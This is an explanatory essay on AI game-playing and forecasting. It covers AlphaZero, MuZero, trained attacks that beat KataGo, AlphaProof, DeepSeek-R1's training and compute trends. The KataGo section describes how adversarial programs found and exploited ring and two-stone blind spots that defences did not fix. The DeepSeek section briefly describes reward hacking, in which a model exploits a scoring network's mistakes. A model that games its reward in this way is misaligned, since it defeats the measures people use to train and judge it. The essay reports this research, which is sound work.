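Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that used hand-written scoring formulas and alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue had. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000. AlphaZero still combined a search with a scoring function, a design Plaat traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, but it replaced the chess knowledge that people had written into both parts.

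AlphaZero lost no chess games to Stockfish, but its margin was smaller than that suggests. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 64%, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The programs also ran on different hardware, AlphaZero on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors with one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions. The more remarkable result is that a method developed for Go beat a program built on decades of specialised work on chess, without using any of that work.

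AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs just to generate the practice games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero used the rules of the game during its search to work out which position would follow each move, so the method could not work where nobody had written the rules down in usable form. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions in its search.

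MuZero has three learned functions. The first, h, turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third, f, gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state:

s₀ = h(o)  
(r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)  
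(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

Here o is the observation and a_k is the kth action the search considers. The hidden states need not look like boards or screens. The network is trained only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities accurately from them, so it can ignore details that don't affect play.

MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi and set new records on Atari games. Earlier learning programs tended to be good at either video games or board games. DeepMind's 2013 Atari player did not look ahead, and AlphaZero needed a game's rules to do so.

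MuZero still received every reward and final result from the actual game during training, so it did not have to discover what counts as success. It could also practise as often as its computers allowed, and losing did no harm. Treating patients meets neither condition, because outcomes may take years to appear and a doctor can't try a million bad treatments to find out why they fail. Hassabis describes AlphaZero as able to master any two-player game in which both sides see everything. DeepMind demonstrated this on three such games, all of which fully met both conditions.

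### How trained opponents beat KataGo

Practising against itself can also leave a program with strange weaknesses. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu first published in 2019, learns by an improved version of AlphaZero's method. It was far stronger than any human player when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Their attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. An untrained program would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so training started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones.

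The first successful attack induced KataGo to pass, ending the game, while the attacker was still ahead under the computer scoring rules. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program and uncovered a much more serious weakness.

The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games (72%).

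The attacker was weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. Other players later used the method to beat several other leading Go programs.

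Self-play probably leaves this gap because it teaches a program about the positions that its own style of play produces. If neither side tries to capture a large ring, misjudging one does not affect the results. Search helps only partly, since the same network selects which moves to examine.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including a small share of training games that started from positions where this attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

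*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed this defence for another year and tested two new ones. The first was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which each part of the board can draw directly on information from every other part. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails for large groups. If so, a transformer might avoid the mistake.

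The results below are for attackers trained against each version after its defence was in place.

| Version attacked | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

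In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions prevented the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network's input included the moves forbidden by that rule.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker, and one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning the general principle, which people grasp easily. The transformer also lost, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, though they do not rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks or against a varied population of opponents.

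In 2026 KataGo moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks are significantly stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is not evidence that KataGo can now withstand a trained attacker, because strength in ordinary play did not protect the earlier versions.

In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He chose two stones because, as he told reporters before the match, humans cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game but won the next two, taking the third by 11.5 points with quiet, skilful play for territory rather than the ring attack.

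The result suggests that the gap between KataGo and top players is smaller than some analysts had assumed. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some thought a top player might need a six-stone handicap. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to establish the size of the gap. KataGo is currently stronger than any human in a normal even game, but the most recent defences that researchers tested in detail still failed against opponents trained to find its mistakes.

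### AlphaFold, AlphaProof and Gemini Deep Think

In *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement of the system, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with scientific problems such as protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem in 2020, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for 200 million proteins.

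AlphaFold 2 used very little of AlphaGo's method beyond deep learning. Its network learned mainly from protein structures already determined in laboratories, which makes it closer to AlexNet than to AlphaGo Zero. It did not learn from rewards, and it predicts structures directly, without a tree search. Part of Hassabis's argument for a connection is that AlphaGo's victory, in a game with an enormous number of possibilities, convinced him that the technology was ready for science. The victory may well have affected what DeepMind chose to work on.

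Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove mathematical statements written in a formal language. An unfinished proof is like a position in a board game, the next step in the argument is like a move, and a complete proof is like a win. A proof checker determines exactly whether a proof is valid, as the rules of Go determine who has won. Together with another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

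Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's general language model, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Hassabis says that it used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo" and that recent Gemini models use some of AlphaGo's and AlphaZero's techniques. He does not say which ones, so they could be anything from a full tree search to training by reward. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, Gemini begins by learning from a vast amount of human writing.

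Hassabis also compares AlphaGo's search with AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs and found a new way to multiply matrices, and with a system of AI agents that debate scientific hypotheses. The first comparison is reasonable, since a computer can run a program and measure how well it does. The second is weaker, because most scientific hypotheses can't be tested this way and a debate between agents has little in common with Monte Carlo tree search.

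### Reinforcement learning without tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually detailed account of how a language model was trained to reason, and its results separate two parts of AlphaGo's method. The first model it describes, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. R1-Zero then learned by reinforcement learning, without any human examples of worked solutions.

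For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code. The answer also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and result in the required format. Training then compared each reward r_i with the others for the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

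If 4 of 16 answers are correct and all use the right format, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones, with limits on how far it can change at once. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Self-play avoids much of this problem because the opponent is always about as good as the player.

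R1-Zero's training rule closely resembles the one from AlphaGo's self-play stage in 2015. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Combining several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been shown how.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, but reported no success. One obstacle it reported was the size of the search. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, while a language model chooses each word or part of a word from about 100,000 options, and an answer can run to thousands of these pieces. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the other obstacle as the difficulty of training a value model that could guide the search. Without good value estimates, the search could not produce better answers for the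 model to learn from, so AlphaGo Zero's cycle of improvement did not start.

This was one company's early attempt, and tree search may still be useful for language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) brings it back into training, but each branch of its tree is a whole step of reasoning instead of part of a word, and the search can continue from the most promising unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. AlphaProof's success fits DeepSeek's explanation, because a proof checker can verify each formal step, whereas it is often hard to tell whether half a page of ordinary reasoning is on the right track.

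The lack of a clear score for some tasks also limited DeepSeek's training. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so for the finished model, R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning. To improve answers to general questions, it used neural networks that imitate human preferences to score them. A model trained for too long on such scores learns to exploit the scoring network's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these networks only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

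R1 is good evidence that learning from rewards works outside games, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo was the reason people tried it. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by reinforcement learning in the 1990s, and DeepSeek's training rule simplifies a general-purpose method from 2017 that others had already applied to language models. R1 also depended on a network that had first learned from human examples, while AlphaGo Zero used none.

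## Forecasts of computer Go: why the victory surprised some experts and not others

In the paper that introduced AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a Go professional to be at least a decade away. They cited three works. Two appeared in 2000 and 2002, and a forecast of at least ten years from 2002 is consistent with a win in 2015. The third was a 2014 Wired article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, said that he did not like making predictions but guessed that a program would need maybe ten years to win without a head start. The claim that AlphaGo came ten years early depends mostly on his guess.

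### What people predicted

Miles Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Seoul match, gives examples of people who had expected a shorter wait. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the past trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Around the same time, according to Alex Champandard, a gathering of experts on game AI agreed that Go programs could improve faster if Google or a similar company made a concerted effort.

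Others gave vaguer forecasts. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, go* that progress had slowed over the previous few years but that programs would eventually match the top professionals. In the Go forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (yoyoma), players discussed how quickly the program Zen was improving, and one guessed that superhuman play was maybe ten years off.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date | Basis |
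|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Yamashita | Superhuman in four years | 2015 | Trend in program strength |
| June 2011 | Forum player | Superhuman in maybe ten years | 2021 | Impression of recent progress |
| 2014 | Coulom | A win without a head start in maybe ten years | 2024 | Judgement |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | Eventually equal to top professionals | none | Further work on tree search |
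| Early 2015 | Bowling | Superhuman in at most five years | 2020 | Judgement |

Yamashita's forecast came closest. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017, so his date was one or two years early. His was also the only forecast in the table that used data and a rule that others could have checked. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on the future of computer Go. More broadly, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that researchers had done little work on forecasting AI, and that most earlier attempts had gone badly.

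The table can't show what most experts thought, because Brundage gathered his examples after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, to argue that not everyone had been surprised. An expert who had privately expected no such win until 2040 had little reason to say so by then.

### How quickly programs had been improving

The best long record of program strength comes from games in which a human gave the program extra stones. In 1997, three trainee professionals in Taiwan each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone head start. Handtalk won two of the three games, which puts it at about 6 kyu, an ordinary club player's level. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots many such games from 1989 to 2017. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped, because the search methods of the time could not use them well in Go. Monte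 Carlo tree search could, because a program can run many of its simulations at once on separate processors.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone (roughly one amateur grade) a year over three decades, with about half of the gain coming from better hardware. Progress was very uneven. In a yearly challenge match with prize money, the smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another time stayed the same for three years.

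Progress was also uneven in the years just before AlphaGo. Zen reached 1 dan on the KGS server in about 2009, 3 dan in August 2010 and 5 dan by June 2011. It earned the 5 dan rank in fast games, running on a cluster of six computers, and one of its developers put it at 4 dan in longer games. Four years later, the best programs had reached only 6 dan.

Games against professionals show the same slowdown. According to *Densei matches*, a list kept at the Dutch research institute CWI, Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Ishida Yoshio in 2013 with a four-stone head start. In 2015 DolBaram beat another 9-dan professional, Cho Chikun, also with four stones, and Crazy Stone lost to him with three. Martin Müller (2015), one of the researchers behind Fuego, said in a conference talk that programs sometimes beat professionals with four stones and lost with three.

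A forecaster's predicted date would have depended heavily on which years of this record seemed typical. On the computer-go.info graph, a top professional counts as a 9-dan amateur, four grades above Zen in 2011.

- Zen's pace from 2009 to 2011 was two grades a year, which gives 2013.
- Grace's long-run average was one grade a year, which gives 2015.
- The pace from 2011 to 2015 was one grade in four years. Starting from 6 dan in 2015, this gives 2027.

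The middle date matches Yamashita's forecast, made during a burst of progress, and the last is close to Coulom's, made during a lull. This shows that two well-informed people could disagree by a decade without disagreeing about any fact, though it doesn't prove that either of them arrived at his forecast this way. All three dates are also rough, because compiling the record required treating several national and online ranking systems as equivalent, and the programs ran on anything from a laptop with two processor cores to AlphaGo's cluster.

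### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend and a sign that little time might remain before far more powerful AI. He did not think Deep Blue's victory in chess had been such a sign. People learn Go largely by intuition, using a general ability to learn that the brain also applies to everything else. Yudkowsky argued that if a neural network could do something similar, that general ability might be less complicated than most people assumed.

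The figure of a decade from Silver and colleagues described expectations rather than measured progress. Their ratings allow a more direct test, because they equate 230 Elo points with about one amateur grade on KGS, so AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone can be converted into grades. DeepMind's tests with parts of AlphaGo removed also show how the lead built up.

| Program | Elo | Gain over the row above | Gain in grades |
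|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2416 | 487 | 2.1 |
| Complete AlphaGo, one machine | 2890 | 474 | 2.1 |
| Complete AlphaGo, many machines | 3140 | 250 | 1.1 |

The total is 5.3 grades. AlphaGo's 77% win rate after giving Crazy Stone four stones is a check on the conversion. Under DeepMind's rules the four stones were worth three free moves, or about three grades, and the win rate corresponds to 210 points, or about one more grade. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was therefore roughly four grades, close to the 4.2 in the table.

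AlphaGo was about five years ahead of the other programs at Grace's average rate of one grade a year, and about twenty years ahead at the slower pace of 2011 to 2015. Yudkowsky's estimate of a decade lies between the two, so the ratings don't refute it, but it depends on which baseline is used. Brundage suggested that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. The long-run average supports that view, and thirty years of data are a better guide than four, particularly since earlier slowdowns had also ended.

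Yudkowsky later argued, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Its components could have developed gradually even though playing strength rose suddenly. In reply, the same page raises the question of whether DeepMind itself saw a jump or its program improved gradually in private.

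DeepMind's tests give only a partial answer to this. The version without the value network was halfway in strength between Crazy Stone and the complete program on one machine. Releasing that version first would have produced two moderate jumps instead of one large one. But it was made by removing a part from the finished program, so the tests don't show how strong the program was from month to month during development. The progress surely looked more sudden because outsiders saw none of the intermediate versions.

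### Hardware, data and people

Brundage's main argument was that AlphaGo had much more computing power and training data, and many more researchers, than earlier programs. He wanted to adjust for these differences before judging how much its algorithms had advanced.

Brundage relied on DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different hardware. He called the version with one graphics card only slightly better than Crazy Stone and possibly no better than the newest version of Zen. The comparison with Zen is fair, because AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was 252 points, about one grade, and an experimental Zen had briefly risen one grade, to 7 dan, that January. But a second card put AlphaGo more than 800 points above Crazy Stone, so it did not need its cluster to be far ahead of every other program. The single-card version was probably so much weaker because its two networks had to compete for the same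 chip.

Brundage also wondered how well Crazy Stone would have done on better hardware. The older programs in Grace's report gained around 100 points each time their computing power doubled, though the gains shrank as they got stronger. To close its 961-point gap with the single-machine AlphaGo, Crazy Stone would have needed almost ten doublings, or about 800 times its 32 processors, even if the gains had never shrunk. With the 1,202 processors in AlphaGo's cluster, it would have gained at most about 520 points. More hardware during play can't explain most of the gap.

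The best comparison is with Darkforest, a program that Tian and Zhu built at Facebook and described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015). Their network learned to predict the next three moves instead of only one. This raised its accuracy on the next move by two percentage points over DeepMind's 2014 network, to 57%, but it improved play a great deal. Without any search, their strongest network held a rank of 3 dan on KGS and won 73% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 rollouts per move, compared with 11% for DeepMind's network. With tree search added, Darkforest reached 5 dan, about level with Zen and Crazy Stone.

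Two researchers had matched the best programs in the world within about a year of the first successful move-prediction networks. Brundage was right that deep learning was already speeding up computer Go before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. Other groups were already working on the step in the table above that the policy network made possible.

AlphaGo differed from Tian and Zhu's Darkforest most clearly in design and training. Darkforest judged positions by rollouts, while AlphaGo also had a value network. DeepMind trained its networks on 50 graphics cards for a total of about 29 days, or 1,450 card-days, not counting the work of generating the value network's training games. Tian and Zhu used four cards for about two weeks, or 56 card-days. Darkforest was not short of human games or of graphics cards during play. Tian and Zhu had about 170,000 games from KGS, slightly more than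 DeepMind used, and got better results from a smaller collection of professional games. Brundage reports that Darkforest's largest version played on 64 cards, eight times as many as AlphaGo used on one machine.

AlphaGo also had a larger team than most Go programs, which Grace found were the work of one or two people or a university group. The AlphaGo paper had 20 authors, and several of them, including David Silver and Aja Huang, already had years of experience with computer Go. The effect of team size on Elo rating is hard to measure, but this part of Brundage's argument looks strong. The value network depended on expensive training data, and making it work inside a fast search was a large engineering job, so a hobbyist could hardly have attempted either.

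Brundage made one mistake about the evidence when he wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without Monte Carlo tree search. He took this as a sign that neural networks could handle high-level strategy. Silver and colleagues reported this result for AlphaGo without rollouts, which still searched a tree of moves. With no search at all, the policy network won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The mistake is understandable, because they wrote in their abstract that the networks without search played at the level of the leading tree-search programs. That was true of the free programs Pachi and Fuego, but not of the commercial ones.

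Other groups caught up quickly after DeepMind published its method. In a 2016 review of contests between humans and programs, Chang-Shing Lee still described a "massive barrier" between AlphaGo and its competitors. In March 2016 Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone head start, one stone fewer than in the previous years' wins. In *Zen19K 8d*, yoyoma reports that Zen later reached 8 dan on KGS after its developers added a value network, but warns that the games were fast and that some opponents might not have been trying hard. The barrier lasted about a year, until March 2017, when the programs FineArt and DeepZenGo each beat the 7-dan professional Ichiriki Ryo with no head start, as CWI records. Zen's developers had also gained funding from the Japanese company Dwango.

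### Brundage's own forecasts

Brundage thought simple extrapolation from data usually beat expert intuition, and he tried it on the Seoul match. DeepMind had measured AlphaGo's rating at two seconds per move on different numbers of graphics cards. Brundage extended that trend to about five minutes per move, on the assumption that more time helps in the same way as more hardware. A rough version of the calculation starts from the ratings with 8 and 280 cards:

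gain per doubling: (3168 − 2890) / log₂(280/8) ≈ 54 points  
doublings from 2 seconds to 5 minutes: log₂(300/2) ≈ 7.2  
projected rating: 3168 + 7.2 × 54 ≈ 3560

Brundage's chart gave a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, partly because DeepMind was improving the program in other ways and Demis Hassabis seemed confident.

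AlphaGo won, as the extrapolation had predicted, but extra thinking time was not the main reason. The assumed five minutes per move was too high, because two hours spread over the 88 moves AlphaGo made in even the shortest game is about 80 seconds each, although it could also search during Lee's turns. More importantly, the extrapolation underestimated how much the program itself would change. DeepMind later rated the Seoul version at 3,739 with five seconds per move, almost 600 points above the version that had played Fan Hui. Better networks had produced a larger gain in five months than the gain projected from 150 times as much thinking time.

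His forecasts for Atari video games went better. Researchers score each game as a percentage, on which 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a professional human tester:

100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

They then take the median over several dozen games. In May 2016 Brundage predicted that the best median score would be between 190% and 250% at the end of the year. By then, two new DeepMind papers had reported results, one near the bottom of that range and the other roughly at the top. Only the higher one counts, since the forecast was about the best score.

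This was a modest success, because Brundage had chosen the range by eye, attached no probability to it and graded it himself. For 2017 he gave probabilities, which make forecasts much easier to score. He put 80% on a median between 300% and 500%, and 90% on no human defeating a program like the Seoul version of AlphaGo in a five-game match. Ke Jie's three losses that May fit the second forecast, but one correct answer at 90% is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

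The Atari forecast was also easier to make than the Go forecasts. It covered only eight months and extrapolated progress that had come almost entirely from deep reinforcement learning. The trend could continue without a new method, and well-funded laboratories were already competing on the same games.

Another way to deal with changing resources is to fix them in the forecast. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers and asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The typical answer was the 2030s. Someone who plays five games a day for thirty years plays about 55,000, while AlphaGo Zero's first training run used roughly 90 times as many. By this standard, AlphaGo's victory was incomplete, because a program has to match human efficiency in learning as well as win. A company also can't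 meet the standard just by buying more computers to generate games.

### What a trend in playing strength leaves out

Extrapolation had worked well in chess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and, in 1995, correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs had used the same basic approach for decades and had gained around 50 Elo points a year as computers got faster and programmers refined the details. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress.

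Progress in computer Go had not been steady, and forecasters could have known this by 2014. It had nearly stalled before 2006 and then accelerated because of a new search method. But a graph of Go programs' ranks shows a new method only after someone has used it to build a strong program, so the graph did not reflect the success of convolutional networks on photographs in 2012 and on Atari games in 2013.

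Specialists in computer Go were not well placed to notice the promise of neural networks. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that programs would eventually match the top professionals, but they expected this to come from tree search with a little added Go knowledge. They also wrote that nobody had yet found a truly successful way for programs to learn games in general. Five months later, two groups published networks that played reasonable Go without search. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MIT Technology Review ran a headline that same month that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

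The trend also reflected small budgets. Hobbyists and university groups had achieved one stone a year, which gave no indication of what 20 people with Google's computers could do. The experts at the gathering that Champandard described were right to say that progress would speed up if a large company tried. Their forecast separated the difficulty of the problem from the amount anyone would spend on it, while a single trend line combines the two.

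A general method produces bigger jumps in some fields than in others. In 2017 AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was worth only about two years of progress at the usual rate for chess, because specialised chess programs were already so strong. In a January 2017 comparison of several fields, Sarah Constantin found clear jumps from deep learning in image and speech recognition, but none in the language tasks with a long enough record. Constantin also thought deep learning had not been shown to beat the trend in strategy games. For Go, that is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo's lead of four grades when running on a single machine, although AlphaGo used far more computing power than its predecessors.

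Forecasters who watched for general methods could not have predicted a precise date, and they might have raised false alarms. After Sutskever and Nair's move-predicting network of 2008, little followed for six years. By the end of 2014 the evidence was stronger, because a deeper version of the same idea played well and Google owned the company that had built it. Bowling's estimate a few weeks later of five years at most was reasonable given those facts.

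## Language models: forecasting from computing power and prediction error

Forecasters of language models, the networks behind chatbots, have a different record of progress to study than forecasters of computer Go had. Nearly all leading language models share one design, the transformer, and improve mainly through more computing power, better data and better training methods. Forecasters can track those inputs and one measure of how well a model predicts text, instead of a separate trend for every task.

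### How the transformer spread

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. The recurrent networks of the time processed words one at a time. A transformer processes all the words at once during training, which suits graphics cards much better. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the transformer beat a recurrent system from three years earlier at translating English into French with 61 times less training compute.

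Its central operation is attention. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens to decide how much information to take from each. If the rows of the tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, the rule is

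softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ gives a high score where a query and a key match well. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In "The stone died because it had no liberties", suppose "it" has scores of 2 for "stone", 1 for "died" and 0 for "because", and ignore the other words. The weights are e², e¹ and e⁰ divided by their sum, or 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model updates its representation of "it" mostly with the value of "stone". The model does this many times in parallel, with different learned parameters, and repeats the process through dozens of layers.

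This rule can also be applied to data other than words. A vision transformer can cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and treat each patch as a token. Computer code is already text, and a protein can be written as text because it is a chain of about 20 kinds of building block, each with its own letter. Fishman and Hancox-Li report in *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) that transformers had by then taken the top five places on ImageNet and led the rankings in object detection and speech recognition. AlphaFold 2 also uses attention.

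Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the switch to transformers as a second narrowing of the field. After the first, the switch to deep learning, vision researchers still used convolutional networks while language researchers used recurrent ones. Transformers then replaced both. They doubt this proves that transformers are the best design for everything, since a design that attracts most researchers also gets most of the improvements. As long as researchers stay with transformers, that doubt matters less for forecasting the next few years than for judging what would have worked best.

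### Why a shared method helps forecasters

A general language model's abilities in translation, programming, mathematics and conversation all start from one expensive training run, so improving that run can improve many of them together. The case for forecasting these abilities from shared inputs depends on this common training as well as a shared architecture. AlphaFold is also a transformer, but it predicts protein structures and little else.

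Anyone forecasting progress in Go had to guess when someone would apply a new method to the game and how much they would spend. Developers of language models already use the method, and the size of a training run depends on chips and data centres that companies must order in advance. Forecasters also have more evidence about language models, because a lesson about training from one task often applies to others.

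Forecasts that rely on the same trend in computing power can all be wrong for the same reason. If training suddenly becomes more efficient, forecasts for programming, mathematics and science will all underestimate the pace of progress. Fifty such forecasts are therefore much closer to one forecast than to fifty independent ones.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* names three drivers of progress in AI: better algorithms, data and computing power. The first two are hard to measure, but anyone who knows a model's size and training data can calculate how many operations its training took. That makes computing power a good place to start, though it doesn't show that computing power matters most.

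### Checking "AI and Compute"

In *AI and compute* (May 2018), OpenAI researchers estimated the computing power used to train well-known AI systems. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. Earlier wording, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gave the doubling time as 3.5 months.

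A doubling time of 3.4 months is consistent with a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That increase takes about 18.2 doublings, or 62 months, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest about 60 months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

A separate estimate of AlexNet's training compute gives a similar ratio. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is 1.6 × 10²³. Dive into Deep Learning's figures for AlexNet come to about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations:

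1.6 × 10²³ / 6.5 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 250,000

For comparison, *AI and compute* cites Moore's Law, the tendency of computer chips to double in capacity about every two years. At that rate, computing power would have grown only sevenfold, so companies were plainly buying many more chips and running them for longer, as well as using better ones.

Extending the trend by five years from AlphaGo Zero shows how much the doubling time matters:

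| Doubling time | Doublings in 5 years | Growth | Largest run in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 17.6 | 205,000-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁸ operations |
| 6 months | 10 | 1,024-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 24 months | 2.5 | 5.7-fold | 9 × 10²³ operations |

If training compute doubles every six months instead of every 3.4, the projected training run after five years is 200 times smaller. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, probably the largest model of its time, in August 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The 2018 trend predicts about 1,600 times that amount, and doubling every six months from AlphaGo Zero predicts about 8 times that amount.

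### The forecasts that money would run out

Ryan Carey argued in July 2018 that training compute could not keep growing tenfold every 0.97 years, because spending would reach a limit. The price of a given amount of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million. The largest technology companies spent about $20 billion a year on research, so spending on a single project could grow 2,000-fold, or 3.3 factors of ten. If the trend continued, it would reach that limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years. A US government project costing 1% of GDP, about $200 billion, could extend the trend to five or six years. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper might add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

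Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. Under Carey's price assumptions, the largest training run would then have cost between $115 billion and $785 billion.

AI researchers also expected the growth to last. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, which received 164 complete responses. Participants saw OpenAI's graph and estimated the probability that the trend would continue. Their combined forecast put the probability of it lasting ten years at more than 75%, though probably few of them had worked out how much ten years of such growth would cost.

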